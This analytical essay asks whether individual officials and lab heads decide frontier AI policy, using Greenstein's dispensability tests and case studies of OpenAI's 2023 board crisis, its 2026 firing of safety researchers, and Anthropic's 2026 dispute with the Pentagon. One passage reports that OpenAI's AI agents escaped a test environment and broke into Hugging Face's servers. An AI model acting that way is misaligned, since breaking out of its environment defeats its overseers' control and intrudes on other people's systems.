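# Frontier AI policy as a game among a few people: how much individual officials and lab leaders matter

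## The claim that a few people decide frontier AI policy

Frontier AI policy is the set of decisions about who may train the most capable AI models, what tests the models must pass before release, who may buy them, and what happens when one turns out to be dangerous. A handful of companies known as frontier labs build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some policy decisions are laws, but many are acts such as a cabinet secretary signing a letter, a company holding back a launch, or a president issuing an order. Because such acts can be traced to particular people, journalists and analysts often explain them by those people's aims, powers and characters. A few-player model is an explanation of this kind, in which a policy outcome results from the choices of a small set of named people.

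The claim behind these models has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that a few people make the decisions. The strong form is that other people in the same offices would have decided differently. Writers often conflate the two, but the weak form can be true while the strong form is false. For example, if a country has one border crossing and one customs officer, that officer makes all the decisions there, but another officer might make the same ones.

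### Games and named players

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, describes a situation by its players, the choices open to them, their payoffs, and their information. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants a given outcome. Information is what each player knows about what the others want and what they have already done.

Suppose a lab's chief executive must either release a new model now or hold it back for six months. A cabinet secretary can then restrict the model or leave it alone. For the chief executive, an unrestricted release is worth 3, a delay is worth 1, and a release that ends in restriction is worth 0. A secretary who fears accidents will restrict any early release, while one who fears losing ground to China will leave the model alone. A chief executive who knows which kind of secretary is in office will delay if the secretary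 fears accidents and release otherwise. One who is unsure, and puts the chance that the secretary fears accidents at p, values a release at 3(1 − p) on average, which is better than a delay if p is below two thirds.

In the case of delay, the secretary does nothing, so reporters have no letter or quarrel to describe, even though the secretary's known views determined the outcome. Accounts based on visible acts will miss this kind of influence and tend to credit the chief executive with restraint that someone else induced.

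Most writing about governments leaves out individual people. "Washington wants to keep chips out of China" treats a state as one mind, and "OpenAI wants lighter rules" does the same for a company. A state or company described this way is called a unitary actor. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), the political scientist Allison explained that this habit assumes a nation has one set of goals, one list of options and a single estimate of each option's consequences. The analyst then explains an act by finding the goal it served. Allison granted that the assumption is useful shorthand for many purposes, but it hides the fact that large organisations and political players make government policy between them.

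Allison's illustration is a chess game that an observer follows only on a screen. The observer will naturally assume that one person is moving the pieces and trying to win. After several games, the observer may start to think that several people with different aims share the pieces and bargain over each move. This could explain a rook's move that loses its own side a knight, which makes no sense as part of a plan to win but leaves that rook in charge of guarding the palace. Allison also allowed that the moves might come from organisations following their standard procedures, an explanation that competes with few-player models as much as with unitary ones.

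Scholars of international relations long preferred to treat the state as a single actor, but Breuning, in *Investigating Leaders*, finds that they have begun to study individuals again. In 2026 Axios, in *Inside the White House's AI power center*, reported a clash between the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. According to its unnamed sources, Cairncross thought that the Treasury had become too involved in the response to new AI models, while Bessent and his allies thought that Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said that the two men were working closely together. Treating the US government as a single actor leaves out the question of whether they were in conflict.

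Explaining policy through named people is harder because the analyst needs to know what each of them wants, and they often have reasons to hide it. Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, accept this difficulty. They prefer a model with hundreds of variables to a simple one that captures only occasional tendencies. The comparison slightly favors their side, since the large model they imagine predicts perfectly.

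Being on the list of players also does not show that a person mattered. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the choices of n people and g(a₁, …, aₙ) be the outcome. Person i is pivotal if a different choice by i would change g with everyone else's choices fixed. A settled plan to restrict a model counts as a choice, even if the occasion to use it never comes. On a board of seven that decides by majority, a 4–3 vote makes each of the four people in the majority pivotal. If the vote is 5–2, nobody is pivotal, though the same seven people decide.

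### Greenstein's two tests

In *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, the political scientist Fred Greenstein (1967) distinguished two tests of whether an explanation of a political event has to mention somebody's personality. People tend to confuse them. A person passes the first, action dispensability, if the outcome would not have happened without their act. They pass the second, actor dispensability, if some likely holders of the same office would have acted differently.

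Greenstein conceded in a footnote that "actor dispensability" is slightly misnamed. Somebody has to hold the office, but the holder's personal characteristics may be dispensable. An earlier draft used "substitutability", which describes the exercise well, since it involves imagining what each of the other available people would have done in that person's place.

An outcome can depend on an official's act without depending on who the official is. In an invented case, a model already on sale turns out to give working instructions for making a nerve agent, and the company refuses to withdraw it. The law lets only one minister order a model off the market. The minister signs the order that evening, and the model is gone by midnight. The act was indispensable, because without the signature the model would have stayed on sale. But the prime minister had considered four other people for the post,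 and each of them would have signed the same order on seeing the same test results. The minister's courage and long-standing dislike of the company's founder, even if real, therefore don't explain the withdrawal.

The weak claim requires that some people's acts be indispensable, and evidence for this is fairly easy to find, such as a signature, a vote or a legal power that nobody else has. The strong claim also requires showing that someone else in the same office would have acted differently. Evidence for that is much thinner, because the other candidates never held the office at that moment.

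Greenstein expected the answers to vary with circumstances. One person's act is more likely to change an outcome when the situation is unstable enough to be changed, when the person is well placed to influence it, and when the person has unusual skill or an unusual weakness. Possible office-holders are more likely to act differently from one another when the situation is new, complicated or contradictory, and when an unusual choice carries no penalty. Greenstein also drew on a list that Robert Lane and David Sears had compiled for public opinion, which includes issues whose consequences are hard to assess and debates conducted in abstract terms. Both descriptions fit arguments about superhuman AI fairly well.

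The political scientist Stephen Dyson restates Greenstein's view. In routine business, leaders are interchangeable. Personality also makes little difference in an obvious emergency, just as everyone runs for the door when the room is on fire. Leaders differ in the wide range of situations in between, where several options look reasonable. The invented minister faced an obvious emergency. If two teams of testers had disagreed about whether the instructions worked, the four other candidates might well have split over what to do.

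Byman and Pollack, writing about foreign policy, give a similar list: individuals matter more when power sits with one leader, when institutions conflict, or in times of great change. In their opening case, the armies of France, Austria and Russia had nearly beaten Prussia by January 1762, when the Russian empress Elizabeth, who detested Prussia, died. Her successor Peter, who idolised the Prussian king, made peace at once and called the Russian armies home, and Prussia survived. If historians are right that Prussia was close to collapse, Peter's act passes Greenstein's first test, because it changed the outcome. The case also provides unusually good evidence on the second test, whether someone else in the same position would have acted differently, because two rulers held the same throne within weeks of each other, during the same war, and chose opposite policies. In most cases the analyst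 has to imagine what another ruler would have done. Byman and Pollack themselves call the case an extreme example.

AI policy in 2026 meets many of the conditions on these lists. The technology is changing quickly, the offices that deal with it are new or in conflict with each other, and nobody has long experience to draw on. That is a reason to take the strong claim seriously, but it does not show that any particular official made a difference. Greenstein warned that an analyst who says a situation was open to one person's influence needs evidence beyond the fact that one person influenced it.

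How much an individual matters also depends on who else was likely to hold the office. Presidents choose secretaries who broadly agree with them, so the realistic alternatives to a given secretary may be very similar. In that case the secretary is dispensable, though the president may not be. The pool of possible lab heads could be wider. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer that there was "a certain randomness" in how a few people came to lead these companies, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*. If much of this was chance, quite different people could have been in charge, but Amodei's remark does not show whether they would have behaved differently under the same competition.

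### What each office can do alone

The table lists powers that one holder can use without first getting anyone else's vote or signature, though few of these powers are final.

| Office | What the holder can do alone | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| President | Sign or revoke an executive order; veto a bill; dismiss a cabinet secretary | Congress passes statutes and budgets; courts can block an order |
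| White House chief of staff | Control which people and proposals reach the president | No legal power over companies or departments; serves at the president's pleasure |
| Secretary of Commerce | Require a licence for exports of chips or models | The president can overrule; the power covers exports, not domestic use in general |
| Secretary of Defense | End the department's business with a lab; exclude a supplier from certain military systems | The power covers defence purchasing; courts can review its use |
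| Secretary of the Treasury | Impose financial sanctions under powers the president has delegated; call in the heads of banks | No direct charge of AI testing |
| State governor | Veto a state bill; direct how state agencies use AI | The legislature can override a veto; Congress can displace state law |
| Lab's chief executive | Release or withhold a model; accept or refuse a contract | The board can dismiss the chief executive |
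| Lab's board | Dismiss the chief executive | Needs a majority of its own members; staff and investors can resist |
| Chip supplier | Decide which customers get scarce chips first | Export rules; contracts already in force |

Two rows list players that are not individual people. A board is a group that acts by vote, and a chip supplier is a company. Treating either as a single player brings back the unitary-actor assumption on a smaller scale.

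The chief of staff has almost no formal power over AI policy, but belongs in the table as a gatekeeper who controls which proposals and people reach the final decision-maker. Axios reported that Susie Wiles, who holds the post, does not usually deal with AI policy day to day. But she was receptive to Bessent's concerns about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial system, and she helped reopen contact with the company. Bessent's influence also extends beyond his legal role. The treasury secretary does not oversee AI testing, but Amazon took its safety concerns about Anthropic to him.

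Authority can also shift without a change in the law. CAISSI (called CAISI until 2026), the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced AI models, formally reports to the secretary of commerce. But in November 2026 its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), so an analyst relying only on the organisation chart would include the wrong person as a player in the game.

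Chief executives of different labs also have quite different powers, even though they share a title. A board's power to dismiss the chief executive matters a good deal where no one person controls the shares, but very little at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg has over 60 percent of the votes (Renta, 2025, *Who Will Control AI?*), enough to replace a hostile board.

### How many players

Those who make the claim disagree about the number of players by a factor of more than a hundred. In *The drama at OpenAI* (2023), the London think tank Chatham House wrote that AI governance lay with "a select few", whom it described as "a tiny cadre of technology leaders, billion-dollar companies and venture capitalists". It was responding to OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive four days earlier, while staff were in revolt against the board. Its list mixes people with firms, so it gives no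 count of people. Renta, writing for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, deliberately separates the two. Her subtitle locates control in "a few individuals" as well as a few companies. Her evidence is about shareholder votes and changes to state corporate law, so it bears on who controls the firms, but not on how far those people control public policy.

The Economist's *Five men control world-changing AI* (2026) gives the best-known count, naming Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. The magazine's companion analysis, *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?*, said that they "hold the fate of Western civilisation in their hands", but its historical comparison was more sober. It scored the five leading figures in each of 11 waves of technology in America, from railways to the internet, on their wealth, their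 companies' peak revenue, employment and market value, and a subjective judgement of how firmly they controlled those companies. Henry Ford came first, while Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all ranked in the bottom half. Altman's board can dismiss him, Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis has a superior at Google.

The magazine picked five people for every technology, so the number does not measure how many people were powerful in AI. A sixth or seventh person might have had nearly as much power. The ranking also covers industrial power in general and includes no policy decisions.

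Axios also names about five people. Its report on the White House opens with the departure of two advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, and says that influence was moving to a broader group. It then discusses Bessent, Wiles, Cairncross, the commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council. No name appears on both lists. Axios introduces its conclusion with the words "If personnel is policy", so the conclusion depends on the slogan, which is a short form of the strong claim. The article supports that claim mainly with the opinions of unnamed officials about who was gaining or losing influence.

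In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nonplus estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The number isn't worth much, because it is based on gut feeling and a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, but the reasoning is more useful. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent, because a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. On that view, a list of only lab heads leaves out the stronger players.

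Some campaigners for stricter AI rules count far more people. They think the beliefs of roughly 100 to 1,000 people determine how much political will there is to act. This need not contradict the smaller counts, which include only those who take the last step. A president can be the only person able to sign an order while several hundred advisers, legislators and officials shape what the president believes and which drafts exist. But once the list reaches 1,000, an analyst can no longer write down what every player wants, which is the main attraction of a few-player model.

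Another objection is that the lists overlook technical staff. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that accounts centred on chief executives miss the power these staff gain from having scarce skills that labs need. An accomplished technologist told the writer that "maybe 100 people" in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Labs pay standout researchers $5 million or more a year, cannot quickly train replacements, and might not survive if many left at once. Staff have used this leverage to push back against military contracts and to demand protection for whistleblowers.

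The figure of 100 is one person's remark, and the commentary acknowledges that the number had grown. It also describes limits on employees' power: a single employee may be unable to stop a release, the company's leaders control the training budget, and when people resign in protest, others take their places, "often with similar ideas". In Greenstein's terms, a researcher who can be replaced this way is about as dispensable as an actor can be. Staff have power when they act together, but it may fade because it depends on their scarcity and the labs increasingly use AI to build AI.

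In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone controls what matters most, the speed of development. "This is not a story about the people," they write. Companies build the systems and decide on their release. Outside evaluators can examine the systems and issue warnings, but they cannot stop a release. Governments can regulate only inside their borders. Each company can slow its own work but not that of the others. If this is right, no lab head is pivotal to the pace of the field, though each may be pivotal to the release of a particular model. Who the players are, and how many, would then depend on the decision under discussion.

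Ben Rhodes, a foreign-policy adviser in the Obama White House, distrusts this line of thought. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) observes that the companies say only government can slow them down, that the government leaves the pace to the market, and that both point to a race with China. He calls the idea that nothing can be done a myth. His complaint has some force, because those who say they cannot act gain from being believed. But it doesn't refute Rosenbacke and colleagues, whose remedy also depends on people. They want a named person behind every consequential decision and a supervisor with the authority to stop a system. Both measures would be of little use if individuals in the right offices could never change what happens.

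## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman, 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and within five days it agreed to take him back. Several of the people involved later testified under oath in a lawsuit, so outsiders know more about this fight than about most decisions at frontier labs. The board was so small that one director's vote could decide who ran the company, but hundreds of employees who had no vote helped to overturn its decision.

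OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later added a business arm, in which Microsoft invested billions of dollars. But the nonprofit's board kept legal control of both, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

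### The five days

On Friday 17 November the board announced Altman's removal, which Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley had supported. Their statement, quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. IT World Canada's *Altman out at OpenAI; Murati appointed interim CEO* (2023) reported that he resigned that evening, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) added that three more people had left, including the director of research. Microsoft first responded mildly, telling the Associated Press that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

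Over the weekend the directors considered a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever described this in a deposition in October 2025. He did not know which company approached the other first, but he recalled a call with Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. He said that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended very quickly. He had opposed the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more open to it, Toner most of all.

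Murati, meanwhile, was pressing for Altman and Brockman to return. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear soon threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. OpenAI staff then published a letter telling the directors to reinstate the two men and resign. The signatories warned that they might otherwise join Microsoft, which had promised jobs for everyone. The number of signatures grew through the day, and *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a summary of the trial evidence, puts it at over 750, from a staff of about 770. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he regretted his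 part in the board's actions.

Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman came back as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary.

### Legal power and power in fact

Neither Microsoft nor the staff could vote the directors out, and no court overruled them. Legally, they could have kept Altman out for as long as they liked, but they had no way to do that and still have a working company.

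Employees supplied most of the pressure by acting together, which is usually hard for a group that large. Suppose an employee values staying at OpenAI under a new chief executive at 6, quitting alone at 4, moving to Microsoft with nearly all colleagues at 8, and staying behind in an emptied office at 2. That employee will stay if the others stay and leave if the others leave. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player prefers to join in only if sure that the others will. The letter provided that assurance because everyone could watch the list of names grow. Microsoft's offer made leaving easier and gave everyone the same place to go.

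The number of signatures is weaker evidence of loyalty to Altman than it seems. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI to "not disintegrate", according to a trial report on Sarkari Forms. Many employees also had money at stake because they held equity in the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later fired, refused to sign; thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, retells this from Aschenbrenner's account and warns that it gives only one side.

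The employees' power depended partly on what the directors wanted, because a threat to wreck the company works only on directors who prefer OpenAI under Altman to a ruined OpenAI. At least one director may not have had that preference. Sutskever testified that executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied to the effect that it would be consistent. Asked for his own view at the time, he said the answer was "definitely" no. If every director had agreed with the remark he attributed to Toner, the staff could have left and the board would still have kept control of what remained.

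### Who was pivotal

Sutskever's vote was pivotal to the dismissal, because four votes is the smallest majority on a board of six and Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to supply another. The votes of D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were just as pivotal, since the board would have split three to three if any one of them had refused. Sutskever stands out because he also did much to start the process. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and four votes would not have been a majority on the previous board of nine.

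Sutskever was pivotal to Altman's firing, but his change of mind on Monday was probably not pivotal to Altman's return. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and the three independent directors could outvote him. His signature on the employees' letter may have shaken them, since he was the only one of the four who worked at the company, but it did not change the majority.

Sutskever also misjudged the employees; he testified that he had not expected them to "feel strongly either way". In terms of the game in the previous section, the directors moved without knowing the staff's payoffs. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced in board matters. A director who had foreseen the letter might have made a public case for dismissal first, or might not have voted for it.

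Murati had no vote, but may have been as important as anyone who did. Sutskever's case against Altman was a 52-page memo to the independent directors, and he testified that most or all of its screenshots had come from her. Without them the board might have had too little to act on. Her part in the reversal is less clear. According to the summary of trial evidence that gives the signature count, she was talking to Altman about his return while privately supporting the board's original decision. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that when Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad".

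Murati and Shear offer a rare comparison because both served as interim chief executive in the same week. Murati was an insider with serious complaints about Altman and Shear was an outsider with no part in the quarrel, yet both ended up putting pressure on the directors who had appointed them. This is some evidence that the situation, with the staff about to walk out, mattered more than who held the job. But the comparison covers only two people over five days, and the board could have looked for someone more stubborn.

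Nadella's offer may have been decisive, because the staff's threat to leave together was far more believable once they had a specific place to go. But almost anyone running Microsoft would have wanted to protect an investment of that size, and other technology companies were also trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers. Even if the offer was indispensable, it is hard to argue that it depended on Nadella's character. Altman's return required his own consent, and he spent the weekend trying to bring it about. It is much harder to say whether the staff would have rallied behind a different founder, because people like Campbell signed for reasons that had little to do with Altman.

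### The evidence about Altman's conduct

Most of the inside accounts come from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft had betrayed the nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns, and that a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty, led to the firing (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She also said that she learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter and was not surprised to find out that way. Sutskever described a more active role for the independent directors. He said that one or all of them asked him to collect the screenshots, and that D'Angelo most likely requested the memo. Both accounts can be true if Sutskever raised his concerns first and the directors then asked for evidence, but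 each witness attributes slightly more of the initiative to the other side.

Sutskever wrote in his memo that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another. Murati testified to similar behavior from her own experience. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

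These witnesses are less independent of one another than they look. Much of the memo repeats what Murati had told Sutskever, and he admitted he had not checked it with the people concerned. In one section, he alleged that Altman had misreported a lawyer's opinion on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before a safety board. Sutskever had not spoken to the lawyer, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the board or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". This makes the memo much weaker evidence, but it does not undermine Murati's and Toner's accounts of their own experiences.

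Altman's defense rests partly on a review that the new board commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board fired Altman because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and his conduct had not required his removal. The full report is not public. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review. When the summary came out, Altman said that he should have handled a disagreement with a former director with more grace. In 2025 he described the episode as a failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included.

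At the trial, Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that it was Musk who had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, through a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury deliberated for two hours, found that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits. Musk promised to appeal, PBS reported.

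### Governance and safety staff after 2023

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. That May, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team together, left the company. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power for research on controlling very capable AI, and dissolved the team when they left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in The Next Web). *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee within weeks. Bret Taylor chaired the committee and led it with three other directors, including Altman. It is odd for a chief executive to sit on the body that checks his own launches, and Altman gave up his seat that September.

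Current and former staff had by then called publicly for whistleblower protection. OpenAI replied that it welcomed rigorous debate and already ran an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The reorganisations continued. The AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024 when its leader resigned. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved all seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. In a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each kind of risk now reported to the head of safety. People can carry on with the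 same work under another manager, so a list of closed teams does not show how much safety work a company does. But Campbell testified that about half of her team left OpenAI rather than take another job there.

In October 2025 OpenAI also completed its conversion to a more conventional for-profit company, a change that Musk's suit sought to undo, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Former employees had asked California's attorney general to step in, and Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* reports that their letter called the plan a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit mission. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so a board can still formally dismiss Altman, though any director considering it would know that he was reinstated after the 2023 dismissal.

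### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company allowed a joint investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, another research group. About a month after they published their report, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact during the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

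OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI claimed that each researcher broke the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). METR declined to comment to NPR.

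Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe separate cases. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and hinted that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. Their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that she had been given the access for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. The three also deny being the source of a press leak about a new model design.

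Later reports suggested why the company was suspicious. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected that model designs had leaked to an outside expert, and it was already worried after the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people use them by habit.

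The two accounts overlap more than either side admits. Even by the letter's account, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. With the rules so unsettled, a researcher could act in good faith and a manager could sincerely see a breach. That would not justify firing people without written reasons, and outsiders cannot judge whether the breaches were real until OpenAI describes them.

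It is also unclear who decided on the firings, so attributing them to Altman is a guess. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about "your decision", but Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him.

The researchers' letter ends by saying that OpenAI "is nothing without its people". Hundreds of employees had posted those words in November 2023 in support of Altman. Wang urged staff to take a stand again, but the conditions that had made them powerful were missing. The 2023 letter made demands that nearly everybody could support, and a new employer was ready to hire them. In 2026 staff would have had to risk their jobs for three colleagues over facts they could not check. Many did care about safety, and 394 had signed a petition in favour of slowing frontier development. But signing a petition is much less risky than resigning, and management can more easily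 ignore it.

### Would another chief executive have led OpenAI elsewhere?

Some of the people who might plausibly have run OpenAI went on to run other labs. Amodei, whom the merger would have put in charge, leads a company that has raised billions from Amazon and Google and sells frontier models. Musk founded xAI, whose approach to safety Campbell thought was probably worse than OpenAI's. Sutskever, by contrast, started a company devoted to research, with no interim products planned. But his investors knew that when they invested, whereas Microsoft had paid OpenAI for something it could sell.

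A chief executive who tried to turn OpenAI into a quieter research institute would therefore have met the same resistance as the board did. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products need enormous computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied, but said the mission did not necessarily need it, Piedmont Exedra reported. Employees with valuable equity and offers from rivals could have left a leader who took her view. Sutskever doubted that the possible leaders would differ much. He testified that whoever ends up in charge of human-level AI will probably be good at gaining power, and that picking that person will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians".

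So OpenAI would probably have become a large commercial company under anyone who could have kept the job. A different leader could have changed more about how the company was run internally. Investors did not prevent Altman from telling directors about ChatGPT before they learned of it from Twitter, and Microsoft did not decide how much computing power the Superalignment team received. Murati's complaints were also about how he dealt with colleagues. Another chief executive could have done these things differently without losing the investors' support, and might then have kept the directors' trust, in which case there would have been no vote in November 2023. Studies of how much chief executives change their companies give some idea of the usual size of such differences, but they cannot show what Murati or Amodei would have done in Altman's place.

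## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei fought publicly with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for anything the law permits. Amodei refused to allow two uses, and the government responded with sanctions that went far beyond ending the contract. Four people made the main decisions: Amodei; Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department; Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary; and President Trump.

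### Two limits and a deadline

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. For a long time nobody at the Pentagon treated these limits as a danger. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, with Hegseth already in office, it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

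That autumn the department planned to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. From December, Amodei and Michael exchanged draft language by email. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law was written before AI changed what surveillance could do. He also repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

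Both sides then made their positions harder to abandon. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and unnamed sources described the negotiations to reporters.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, but the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers whose products might be sabotaged or manipulated.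 He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do.

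At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. In his post, he called Anthropic a radical left company that was trying to force the military to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and accused the company of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March.

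### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because the department had designated it under two statutes. The older statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, whereas the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers to "any person" and covers attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a product.

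In California, Lin blocked the sanctions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the older statute. Government lawyers had already conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for his announced ban on all commerce with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's site, records their assurance that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

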